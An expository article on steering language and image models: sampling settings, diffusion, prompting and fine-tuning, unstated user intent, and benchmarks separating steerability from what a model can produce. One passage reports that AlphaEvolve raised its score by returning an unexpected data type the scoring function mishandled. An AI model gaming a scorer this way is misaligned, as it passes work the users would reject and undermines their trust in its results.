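# Steering generative models toward what a user wants: iterative refinement, constraints, changing prompts and reinforcement learning

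## How generative models produce outputs and where a user can intervene

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from a large collection of text, images or code to produce new examples of the same kind. The two most widely used kinds are large language models, which write text and code and run chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and diffusion models, which make images. People direct both mainly through prompts, which are requests in ordinary language. Steering is a broader term for any deliberate attempt to bring a model's output closer to what a person has in mind. It often fails even when the model can produce the desired output.

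A model asked to change two properties of a text can get one right and the other wrong. For example, a user may want a passage of plain prose made harder to read but less formal, perhaps because it belongs to a rambling character in a novel. The first rewrite is harder to read but more formal than the original. The user adds "keep it casual", but the next version has longer words and is still more formal than the original, as are further attempts. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of language models built around requests of this type. It includes an example of the opposite request, more formal but easier to read, in which a model changed "well this happened last night" to "The aforementioned incident transpired last night". The new sentence is more formal, as requested, but harder to read.

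Nothing in the request is contradictory. Chang and colleagues measure reading difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the American school year a reader would need:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

They measure formality with the Heylighen-Dewaele score, which rises with nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles and falls with pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. Sentence length does not affect it. A passage with 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word has a reading grade of 5.6. If a writer joins its sentences with "and so" and "I mean" until they average 30 words, and keeps the same syllables per word, the grade rises to 12.6 while the extra pronouns and adverbs lower the formality score. The user wants long, chatty sentences like these, and a language model can write them.

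### Writing one token at a time

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model picks a token from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, adds it to the text so far, and starts the calculation again. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) goes through one such step in detail.

The model begins from its context, which holds any standing instructions, the user's prompt, the passage to rewrite and whatever the model has already written. The network condenses all of this into a list of numbers, the vector *h*. Every token *i* in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, *w*ᵢ, which training has fixed, plus a fixed adjustment *b*ᵢ. The token's raw score is

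*z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ

and it is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. Since *h* changes with the context and *w*ᵢ does not, the same word can score well in one passage and badly in another.

Raw scores can be negative and need not sum to 1, so the softmax formula converts them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, a customer-support system has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to 19.125, so the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The computer then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and finds where it falls when the four probabilities are laid end to end. Any number below 0.637 selects the first token, but a draw of 0.70 selects the second, even though the first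 was about three times as likely.

Temperature is a setting, *T*, that divides every score before the softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

With the same four scores, Hydari and Iqbal get these probabilities:

| Temperature | look up order | escalate case | ask to clarify | deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
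| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

Low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token and high temperature spreads it out. The order of the tokens never changes, only the odds: the first token beats the second by about ten to one at *T* = 0.5 and by less than two to one at *T* = 2. As *T* approaches zero the procedure turns into greedy decoding, which takes the top token every time and involves no chance. (Zero itself would mean dividing by zero, so software that offers a temperature of 0 usually treats it as an instruction to decode greedily.)

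Two other common settings exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities total at least *p*, so the set shrinks when one continuation is obvious and grows when many are plausible. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that a set of variable size is preferable because a fixed *k* lets in gibberish when the distribution is sharp and excludes reasonable variety when it is flat.

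None of these settings directly controls formality. If stiff words hold most of the probability, lowering the temperature produces more of them, while raising it makes both casual words and nonsense more likely. No step in the loop scores the finished passage. The user's request concerns the whole text, but it can affect the output only through the probabilities of each next token. Each chosen token also becomes part of the context for the rest, so a rewrite that opens with "So" gives the model a different text to continue than one that opens with "The". Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of twenty tokens.

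The "random" numbers used in the draw come from a deterministic algorithm, and the seed is the number that sets its starting point. The same seed reproduces the same text exactly if the model, context, settings and numerical conditions are also the same. A seed often cannot guarantee this on a commercial service, because the operator processes many users' requests together, which introduces small numerical differences into the scores. Regeneration, or resampling, means asking again with a different seed and without showing the model its earlier attempt. This draws again from the same distribution, so if nearly all of that distribution is formal text, the next output will probably be formal too.

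### Turning noise into an image

Diffusion models, by contrast, learn to reverse a process like diffusion in physics, which gives them their name. *Image Generation Models* (2026) compares this process to a sugar cube dissolving in a cup of tea, where the molecules spread through the liquid until no cube remains.

For training, engineers take real pictures and add random noise in small steps until nothing else is left. This part follows a fixed recipe and involves no learning. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, express the state of the picture at any point along the way as

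noisy image = *a* × clean image + √(1 − *a*²) × noise

where *a* falls from nearly 1, a picture with barely a speckle on it, to nearly 0. The network sees noisy images and learns to estimate the noise in them. An estimate of the noise is also, by rearranging the equation, an estimate of the clean image.

To generate a new picture, the program starts from a canvas of random noise. The network estimates the clean image behind it, and the program moves the canvas part of the way towards that estimate, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats at a slightly lower noise level. In a text-to-image system, the prompt feeds into the network's estimate at each step. The classic version of the method needs about 1,000 steps, though later ones need far fewer and some only one. The classic version cannot jump straight to the first estimate, because a very noisy canvas is compatible with many pictures and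 the best single guess is their average, which is a blur. Lai and colleagues describe the progression as coarse to fine, with early steps setting the global structure and later steps filling in detail. A cat's position in the frame, for example, is settled long before its fur becomes visible.

A seed therefore works differently in image generation. According to *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), it controls both the starting noise and the fresh noise at each later step, but the starting noise affects the picture far more. The starting noise strongly influences colours, poses and composition, whatever the prompt is about. For example, *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that images of a lion and a cat generated separately from the same seed often share a broad spatial arrangement. Someone who likes the layout of an image but wants another animal in it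 can keep the seed and edit the prompt, with a fair chance of keeping the layout. The user rewriting text can't do the same, because a text seed only fixes the random numbers used for sampling, and changing the prompt changes the distributions they sample from, so no seed corresponds to a quality such as a casual tone.

### Four places to intervene

*AI Steerability 360*, a software toolkit from IBM Research (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), sorts steering methods by whether they act on the prompt, the sampling process, the model's internal state while it runs, or its weights, the numbers that training has fixed.

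Prompting changes the input text, so the same weights compute different probabilities. Constrained generation changes the sampling step by ruling out some tokens before one is drawn. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) defines a grammar-based form, in which the decoder may choose only tokens that keep the output valid under a set of format rules. Activation editing changes the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between reading the context and scoring the next token. In a common version, the engineer records activations on contrasting texts, such as casual and formal ones, takes the difference, and adds it to the model's activations as it generates text. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. Each output the model produces receives a number, called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable.

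The term "steering" has no settled meaning in this literature. Miehling and colleagues use it for all four, while Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, reserve it for activation editing. They compare generation to a path across a landscape, where prompting moves the starting point, activation editing deflects the path, and retraining reshapes the ground. The methods therefore differ in how easily they can be undone. Deleting the prompt or no longer adding the difference vector restores the model's original behavior. A change in the weights applies to every later request, and undoing it generally means going back to a saved copy.

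These methods also differ in who can use them. Someone typing into a chat application controls the prompt and perhaps the temperature. Activation editing requires access to the running network, and changing the weights requires either the model's files or a company willing to train the model for a customer.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model so that its weights change. The training may use examples of good outputs, such as pairs of plain passages and rambling rewrites, or it may use rewards, in which case it is reinforcement learning. Some versions adjust all the weights. Others freeze most of the model and train a small number of added or selected parameters, which takes fewer computing resources but still requires a training run.

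Best-of-N leaves the weights alone. The program generates N outputs from the same prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. For the rewriting request, Chang and colleagues score each draft by its distance from the reading level and formality the user asked for, and keep the closest. The arithmetic is simple if the draws are independent. When a single draft has probability *q* of being acceptable, the chance that at least one of N is acceptable is

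1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

With *q* at 2 per cent, 32 drafts give a 48 per cent chance of at least one success, and 128 drafts give 92 per cent. With *q* at zero, no number of drafts helps. The same score could instead serve as the reward in fine-tuning, which is meant to raise *q* itself. Best-of-N requires generating N drafts for every request, while fine-tuning requires one training run beforehand.

### Asking, inspecting and asking again

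Most people steer a model informally, by asking for something, looking at the output, and asking again. *Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications* (Luera, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) separates the input a user supplies at the outset, which is the material to work on, from the prompt, which is the request to do something with it. In the running example, the plain passage is the input and "make this harder to read but less formal" is the prompt. After reading the first rewrite, the user can regenerate it, reword the prompt, or return the rewrite to the model and say what is wrong with it. Many applications add other controls, such as sliders or a way to select one part of an output to change.

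Inspecting outputs in this loop helps users clarify what they want as well as catch mistakes. Yan and Cheng (2026) point out in *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* that people often clarify their goals by generating something, observing it and revising. A user's intent, meaning what they want from the output, including the parts they haven't yet worked out, may be clearer after the third draft than before the first.

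A program can replace the person in the loop, and usually does in best-of-N and reinforcement learning. An automatic scorer can grade a thousand drafts while a person reads one, and a rule-based scorer always gives the same draft the same grade. But a scorer measures only a proxy, a quantity somebody chose to stand in for intent. The two formulas for the rewriting request would give a high score to a single enormous sentence padded with "like", "totally" and "you know", because the padding lengthens the sentence and shifts the mix of parts of speech in the right direction. A person would probably reject that draft, and might realise only on reading it that by "harder to read" they had meant a denser argument.

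## User intent and what a request leaves unsaid

User intent includes wants that a person has not stated or not yet worked out. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, uses a stricter definition from the philosophy of mind, in which intent is the condition a result must meet to satisfy a person's desire or intention. Intent is easy to confuse with the person's literal instruction, the preferences their choices reveal, and their interests.

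What a user literally asks for, what they intend, what they choose and what is in their interest can all differ, even for one short speech. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, use the example of a toast for a friend's retirement party. Suppose the user types "write a funny five-minute toast for Taylor's retirement". Five minutes of stock golf jokes would satisfy the literal instruction. The user intends the toast to make Taylor feel appreciated, with jokes about things the two of them did at work, but didn't think to say so. Choosing between drafts late at night, they keep picking the one with the cruellest joke because it makes them laugh. Since they lose their place when reading aloud, it would be in their interest to speak for two minutes from a card.

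The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers each of these as a possible goal for an AI system and finds problems with each. It compares literal obedience to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Choices are hard to interpret because many goals fit the same behaviour. The late-night clicks could reflect a wish for a cruel toast or a private taste for cruel jokes. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful, so a system may sometimes have good reason not to fulfil them. Intent is still the relevant target for steering, which concerns whether people can get what they want rather than what a system ought to do.

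An underspecified request is one that several different outputs would satisfy, only some of which the user wants. Let *R* be the set of outputs that fit the request and *A* the set the user would accept. The request is underspecified when some of *R* lies inside *A* and some outside it, and complete when all of *R* lies inside *A*. A complete request need not describe everything. If the user would be equally happy with "Friends" or "Good evening" as an opening, the request can leave that open. (Usage varies. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reserves "underspecified" for clear problems with missing facts, and calls a request with several readings "ambiguous".)

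### Omitted, inexpressible or undecided

Sometimes the user knows a requirement but leaves it out. If asked, they would say at once that Taylor's divorce is off limits. An unwritten house style is harder because a magazine editor could state only some of it on request, such as whether to spell out numbers. Other parts come to mind only when a draft breaks them, such as when an obituary includes a pun that would suit the arts page.

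*GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem among app designers, whose products may now include screens that a model generates on demand. A designer can restrict the model to approved buttons and menus, but this excludes custom components the designer would have accepted and still allows combinations that clash with the rest of the app. With GUIDE, the designer instead corrects a generated screen, and the system uses the edits to adjust the prompt and a scoring model. In a blind rating, 12 practitioners preferred the adjusted system's screens to those from a baseline that had example screens and a written style guide. A model wrote that guide, so the baseline might have done better with one the designers wrote carefully themselves.

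A user may also know what they want but be unable to put it into words. Someone choosing wallpaper might want an abstract pattern that is busy without being restless, and reject nine samples before accepting the tenth, without being able to name the difference. Ram and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". A list of every pixel's colour would describe the pattern exactly, but only someone who already had the pattern could write it. The user lacks a description that is more precise than a vague adjective but less complete than the finished pattern, and a textile designer might have the vocabulary for one. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool for people who lack the vocabulary to describe what they want. It displays qualities such as directness and warmth as controls, on the principle that recognising an option is easier than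 recalling it.

The third possibility is that the user hasn't decided. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, describe someone who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels wrong, so they ask for "a unique tone" but can't say which. An emotional version is too much and a cooler one too distant. Only several turns later do they realise that they want an essay that reveals a lot about them in a restrained voice. Kim and colleagues represent intent at turn *t* as a set of requirements *I*ₜ that grows during the conversation:

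*I*₀ ⊆ *I*₁ ⊆ … ⊆ *I*_T

At each turn, a draft or question could also bring up refinements that the user has not formed but would adopt. The user can ask only for what is already in *I*ₜ. For example, someone who knows they want a pet in the picture but has not settled on a cat can say little more than "maybe another type of pet?"

It is unclear whether the drafts in the essay example uncovered a preference or created one. Kim and colleagues train their models on simulated users who have a complete tree of preferences from the start, so there is always something to discover. They acknowledge that real people may form their preferences entirely during the exchange, or abandon them later. *Intention Is All You Need* (Sarkar, 2024) cites several studies in which generative AI made people's intentions more alike. A different first draft might have led the user to want a different essay, in which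 case the set *A* did not exist in full when they made the request.

A rough test can separate the three cases. If the person can answer a direct question about the detail, they had left it out. If they can't answer but sort examples the same way on two occasions, they know what they want but can't express it. If their sorting changes with what they have just seen, they are probably undecided. The test is rough because people often make up an answer when asked.

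### What gets lost between a wish and a score

Even a requirement the user has settled on can be lost before it affects the model. Yan and Cheng trace how this happens in image generation, where developers turn users' words and judgments into numerical objectives. The wallpaper buyer's words, "busy but not restless", leave out most of what makes the tenth pattern right. A choice between two patterns records which one the buyer preferred, but not whether colour or density decided it. A rating also records how much the buyer liked the pattern, but not why. Developers then fit a scoring function to many such judgments, or use a ready-made measure such as aesthetic quality, and an estimate of what people generally find attractive replaces the buyer's own taste.

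Combining several scores also loses information about what a user wants, because developers usually fix the weights in advance while users change their priorities as they go. Yan and Cheng describe a user who first cares most about whether images match the prompt, then wants more variety after seeing a few. They call the overall mismatch between scores and what users want the Human-Proxy Gap, and distinguish it from prediction error. A scoring function could predict ratings perfectly and still score highly images that a user dislikes, because the ratings lack information about what that user wants.

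### Would a complete request be enough?

One response to all this is that users should simply say what they want. The argument has three premises:

1. Before making the request, the user has a settled intent, so every possible output is either acceptable or not.
2. The user can write, at reasonable cost, a request that only acceptable outputs satisfy.
3. If the model can produce an output that satisfies a request, it will.

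Therefore, a user can get an acceptable output whenever the model can produce one that fits a complete request, and any failure to get one is due to the request.

There is decent evidence that stating requirements in the prompt helps. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that included some requirements and omitted others, then automatically checked whether the outputs met each one. Accuracy was 22.6 per cent lower on average when the prompt omitted a requirement. When a prompt contained just one requirement, models met it 98.7 per cent of the time.

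The second premise is doubtful because writing a complete request can take more work than doing the task. Subramonyam and colleagues use the term "gulf of envisioning" for the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it. To request the toast in full, the user has to choose the stories, order, length and tone, which is much of the work of writing it. Similarly, a user who wants a two-page document cut to one page would have to say which nuances to keep. Extra detail is worthwhile only while it takes less time to write than it saves in reading and correcting drafts. A user who wants a single toast reaches that limit early, but far more detail is worth writing for a company that will run the same prompt a million times.

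The first premise fails when goals form during the work. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs. Users give it a problem statement, a starting program and a function that scores candidates. They often began with a clear objective, such as packing as many spheres as possible around another sphere, but worked out how to pose the problem only after seeing results. Not all revisions to the problem involved new goals. AlphaEvolve sometimes raised its score by returning an unexpected type of data that the scoring function mishandled. Any mathematician would have rejected such output from the start, but the users had not foreseen the need for a rule against it.

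Stronger evidence against a settled intent comes from people whose standards changed as they judged outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. Its nine participants graded a model's attempts to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade some outputs to work out their criteria. Five wanted to add criteria partway through and also reinterpreted existing ones. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that most of the entities being proper nouns was enough.

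*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that people in such studies are reacting to the particular outputs in front of them rather than changing their minds. The explanation seems to vary by case. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant scoring medical cases by blood loss added the patient's age after noticing that losing blood is more serious for a child. That participant seems to have remembered something they already knew. Relaxing "all" to "most" after seeing what the model produces looks more like adjusting the standard to the model.

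As for the third premise, models can miss requirements that the user has stated clearly. When Yang and colleagues put 19 requirements in one prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0 per cent of them on average and Llama 3.3 70B, a smaller open model, met 79.7 per cent. If a model had an independent 85 per cent chance of meeting each requirement, it would meet all 19 only about 5 per cent of the time. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are probably too low for current ones, and this objection should weaken as models improve. But better models won't remove conflicts between requirements, such as when a request for an easily skimmed product description conflicts with other formatting rules. Yang and colleagues also searched for the best subset of requirements to include. The prompts they found were over 40 per cent shorter and 3.8 per cent more accurate, partly because they left out things the model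 did anyway.

### How often requests fall short, and what models assume

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, examined 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a query after seeing an answer from a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a report. The cases came from two weeks of logs from three junior researchers. In 176 of them, or 87 per cent, the final version contained information missing from the first. Among those 176, the first version lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or place, in 45 per cent of cases, a technical term in 37 per cent, and a preference about the answer in 33 per cent. People who were happy with the first answer had no reason to reword their query, so the 87 per cent does not apply to queries in general.

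In *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), an automatic classifier labelled between 15.9 and 53.4 per cent of benchmark questions as underspecified, depending on the dataset. These figures are a rough guide to what users leave unsaid, because people compile benchmarks to test models, and users may well leave out more.

Models usually fill gaps in a request without comment. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on factual questions after removing the thing each question was about. Models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7 per cent of the time and answered the rest. The share of all prompts answered correctly fell from 59.9 to 31.8 per cent, and the error rate among the questions they did answer rose from about 39 to 52 per cent. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, yet rarely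 ask for clarification when answering, so inability to spot the problem is not the whole explanation.

Models meet some types of unstated requirement more reliably than others. Yang and colleagues counted a requirement as guessed if the model met it at least 98 per cent of the time without being told. This happened in 41.1 per cent of cases overall, 70.7 per cent for formatting and 22.9 per cent for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. Updating a model can also change which unstated requirements it meets. An update to GPT-4o between May and August 2024 made it 48 per cent less likely to produce easily skimmed text when the prompt didn't request it.

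These assumptions can be hard for the user to notice. Wen and colleagues removed details from complete queries and gave both versions to three agents. Answers to the shortened queries covered less of what the original queries asked for, but the cited sources supported the claims just as well. A user could therefore receive a well-documented report on a slightly different question. Comparing several outputs is not a reliable check either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on short programming problems with incomplete descriptions. For 50.3 to 73.0 per cent of the problems in one set, depending on the model and version, all ten programs a model wrote behaved identically. Agreement among samples shows that the model has a strong default, which may not be what the user wants.

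### Telling an omission from an open decision

If a user has left out something they know, a short question can recover it. If they haven't decided, they may not be able to answer, and contrasting drafts may be more useful. Kim and colleagues saw this difference when they instructed two small models to help simulated users discover their preferences. Llama 3.1 8B mostly asked questions the users couldn't answer, and the share of preferences uncovered in a drawing task fell from 45.6 to 40.0 per cent. Qwen3 8B offered concrete options, and its share in creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0 per cent. The simulation's rules partly guarantee this result, because users can't state preferences they haven't yet discovered.

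It is an open question whether a system can tell the two situations apart with real people. Ram and colleagues found that current systems almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment, and the same few words can express either. Simulated users can't answer the question, because their programmers decide in advance what they know.

An experiment could instead record what real people have decided before they see any output. Researchers would ask half the participants detailed questions beforehand and ask the other half none, because the questions themselves might prompt decisions. Everyone would sort the same examples before and after the session. A detail would count as omitted if people could state it in advance and sorted the examples consistently on it, and as undecided if their sorting on it changed. The experiment would show that a system can usefully distinguish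 the two if the system could predict these labels from the request and the first few turns, and if users reached an acceptable output sooner when it acted on its predictions.

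## Steerability, and how it differs from what a model can produce

A user may get a poor result because the model can't produce anything better, or because it can but the user never gets it to do so. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) separates these two causes with a short equation.

Let *X* be the set of all conceivable outputs of some kind, such as all possible images. The producible set *S*ₘ contains the ones that a model *m* can generate. A reward function *r* represents the user's goal by giving each output a number for how well it meets that goal. (Unlike a reward used in training, *r* is the user's own valuation rather than a proxy for it.) The highest reward anywhere in *X* is *r*ᵐᵃˣ(*X*), and the highest within the producible set is *r*ᵐᵃˣ(*S*ₘ). Finally, *h*(*m*, *r*) is the output the user actually ends up with. Then

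*r*ᵐᵃˣ(*X*) − *r*(*h*(*m*, *r*)) = [*r*ᵐᵃˣ(*X*) − *r*ᵐᵃˣ(*S*ₘ)] + [*r*ᵐᵃˣ(*S*ₘ) − *r*(*h*(*m*, *r*))]

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap.

Suppose someone wants an illustration for a children's book and would score the best conceivable picture 10. The best picture the model can make would score 8, and the one they have after an evening of prompting scores 5. The producibility gap is 2 (10 − 8) and the steerability gap is 3 (8 − 5). Better prompts or a better interface could recover up to 3 points, but the other 2 require a different model.

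The equation holds because *r*ᵐᵃˣ(*S*ₘ) cancels out. Neither gap can be negative, because the user's output comes from the producible set, which lies within *X*. The equation is useful because most evaluations either ignore the second gap or combine the two. Standard scores for image quality depend only on the images a model makes, and user studies usually record only how well people did overall.

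A workable definition of what a language model "can generate" has to exclude outputs that would practically never occur. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a model that samples from the full distribution could in principle write any text within its length limit. If the producible set included all such text, even a very weak model's failure to write a good novel would count as a steering problem.

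### Copying the model's own output

Measuring the steerability gap directly would require knowing the user's goal and searching the whole producible set for the output that best meets it. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by supplying the goal. They sample an output *x*_g from the model, show it to a participant, and ask the participant to reproduce it with the same model. The reward is

*r*(*x*) = −*d*(*x*_g, *x*)

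where *d* is how different two outputs look to other people, and is zero for a perfect copy. Since the model has already made *x*_g, a perfect copy is producible and the producibility gap is zero. Whatever distance remains between the goal and the participant's result is the steerability gap.

An earlier test, *ArtWhisperer* (Vodrahalli and Zou, 2023), lacked this safeguard. It collected 51,026 attempts from an online game in which players tried to reproduce target images with the image model Stable Diffusion, and it measured steerability as the expected number of attempts to reach a good similarity score. Some targets were photographs and other images from Wikipedia, so a player could fail because no prompt would have worked, although the designers chose seeds that brought the model near each target.

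Vafa and colleagues tested ten image models from 2022 to 2024, including DALL-E 2 and 3, two versions of Flux and four of Stable Diffusion. They made 554 goal images by giving the models captions from a public dataset. The 277 participants had five attempts to reproduce each goal image and saw the result each time, but they didn't know the goal image's caption or seed. Other people then rated how satisfied they would be if they had wanted the goal image and received the attempt instead. They rated 60 per cent of attempts unsatisfactory. They would have been "very unsatisfied" with 27 per cent and "very satisfied" with 10 per cent. Repeated attempts helped modestly, and larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family.

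These failures could come from poor descriptions or from models that ignore good ones. To find out which, the researchers showed judges a participant's prompt and asked whether it better described the goal image or the image the model had produced. For 54 per cent of first prompts, the judges chose the goal. This is weak evidence against the models, because a prompt such as "A lighthouse at dusk" can fit two different pictures equally well. Even if a model followed every prompt faithfully, judges forced to choose might pick the goal about half the time. For fifth prompts, they chose the goal 62 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent for DALL-E 2, which is harder to explain this way.

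In a smaller study, five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrote news headlines in particular styles, and 62 participants tried to get the same models to produce 118 of these rewrites. Participants saw the original headline and the target rewrite, but could not use words that appeared only in the target, since otherwise they could have told the model to repeat it. Raters were very satisfied with the results 17 per cent of the time.

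The ban on words makes this figure hard to apply to ordinary writing. One goal was the headline "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant could not mention *The Sopranos*, give Michael's first name or request a "critical analysis", so they asked for something like a sceptical scientific article. Anyone who wanted that headline would have used the banned words. The experiment is more relevant to people who lack the vocabulary for what they want, like the wallpaper buyer.

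### Evidence from newer image models

Nobody appears to have repeated the reproduction benchmark on the leading models of 2026, but other tests suggest that models now follow descriptions more closely. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) compared four newer models on 48 detailed prompts, one of which specified a kitchen with exactly four chairs and two stools. The best two, Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2, missed an average of 0.5 requirements per prompt, while the others missed 1.4. Users still have to write such detailed prompts themselves.

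Prompts can still make a large difference. On *GenOlympiad* (2026), a set of image tasks at the edge of what current models can do, the image model GPT-Image-2.5 raised its strict score from 14.9 to 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its prompts. The image model had not changed, so it could already make the better pictures, and at least 18 points of the original shortfall were a steerability gap. Another rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, brought almost no overall improvement. Even GPT-5.6 Sol barely helped with spatial tasks, where the image model may be unable to make the right picture or may need a prompt that neither rewriter found.

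The closest test to the original is *AtelierEval* (2026), in which 24 novices and 24 skilled users wrote prompts to imitate target images. They wrote one prompt per target and had no chance to see the result and revise. The researchers generated four pictures from each prompt, and an automatic judge checked them against a list of features in the target. These are the average percentages of features present in the prompt and in the best of the four pictures:

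| | Novices | Skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 40.4 | 71.3 |
| Picture from GPT-Image-1 | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| Picture from Flux.1 Pro | 40.9 | 53.3 |

With GPT-Image-1, the pictures had about as many of the target's features as the prompts did, which suggests that most of the loss occurred when people described the target. With Flux.1 Pro, skilled users lost a further 18 points between prompt and picture. Every image model had the same targets, and Flux may have been unable to produce some of them, so that loss could reflect either poor steerability or a limit on what Flux can produce.

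### A model that can make only one thing

Suppose a model produces the same picture of a lighthouse whatever the prompt. Its steerability gap is zero for every user, because the only picture it can make is also the best it can make. Someone who wants a portrait of their grandmother loses nearly all 10 points, but the whole loss is a producibility gap. Calling this model perfectly steerable is odd, since nothing the user does changes the picture. The steerability gap measures how far users fall short of the best the model can produce, not how well the model responds to them. Vafa and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that an evaluation needs to report both gaps.

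They also tested a milder restriction, limiting Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to one, two or three seeds instead of the usual four billion-plus. With one seed, the goal image and every attempt began from the same noise, which made the layout easier for participants to match. To estimate producibility, they took 50 pictures made by models outside the Stable Diffusion family and searched for the closest match each version could produce.

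With fewer seeds, participants came closer to their goals, but the model matched the outside pictures less closely. The search tried at most 30 combinations of prompt and seed for each picture, so it only roughly estimates the best each version could do. In a separate survey, letting users choose their own seeds made no significant difference, presumably because few people would find a useful one among billions.

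A model that can produce a wider range of outputs is not always harder to steer. DALL-E 3 is more sophisticated than DALL-E 2, and its users came at least as close to their goals as DALL-E 2's users did.

### Is copying a picture like wanting one?

Copying a visible target is in some ways easier than pursuing a goal in one's head, because the target never changes and the participant can check each attempt against it. The essay writer who was still looking for the right tone had no fixed target to check attempts against.

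Copying is harder in another respect. Someone who wants a cat on a windowsill for a newsletter would be happy with any of thousands of different pictures, but on the benchmark, a different cat or window counts as distance from the goal. So a model could do badly on the benchmark and still have a steerability gap of zero for this user.

Goals sampled from a model's responses to ordinary captions are mostly typical of what it produces. If a language model nearly always writes formally, a casual but hard-to-read passage will rarely be sampled as a goal, even though its users may struggle to get one.

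The 60 per cent figure therefore applies best to work with a fixed target, such as recreating a picture a client has already approved. It is not an estimate of how often ordinary users are dissatisfied. The benchmark is more reliable for comparing ways of steering the same model. For example, participants improved more when they could choose among suggested images, so part of the gap comes from relying on text prompts.

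### Reachable and controllable sets

*GENCTRL* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) borrows its definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to direct systems such as aircraft and robots. It treats a conversation with a model as a system to control. The conversation begins with an opening text *x*₀, and the user then supplies an input at each turn. A scoring function converts each output into a measured value *y*, such as its number of characters.

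If *U* is the set of allowed inputs, the reachable set after *t* turns is

*R*(*x*₀, *U*, *t*) = {*y* : some inputs *u*₀, …, *u*ₜ₋₁ from *U* lead to *y* at turn *t*}

A model is controllable on a set of values if it can reach all of them from every opening. A single opening could make a model fail this test, so the researchers also define an α-controllable set, which contains the values reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of openings. For example, if three-quarters of openings allow a five-character reply, five is in the set when α is 0.25.

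To estimate a reachable set, they run many conversations with random inputs and record which values appear. For a continuous quantity such as formality, they first divide the scale into *N* bins. If a bin has a probability of at least *p* of appearing in each conversation, the chance that *m* conversations all miss it is at most (1 − *p*)ᵐ. The chance of missing one or more of *N* such bins is at most *N*(1 − *p*)ᵐ. To keep this below a chosen error rate δ, and provided *m* is also at least *N*, they need

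*m* ≥ ln(δ/*N*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

With 10 bins and both *p* and δ at 0.05, 104 conversations are enough. Estimating the controllable set means repeating the process from many random openings and keeping only the values that appear for all of them. A value that is reachable from fewer than 90 per cent of openings has at most about a 0.16 per cent chance of being kept after 61 openings, assuming the reachable sets are accurate.

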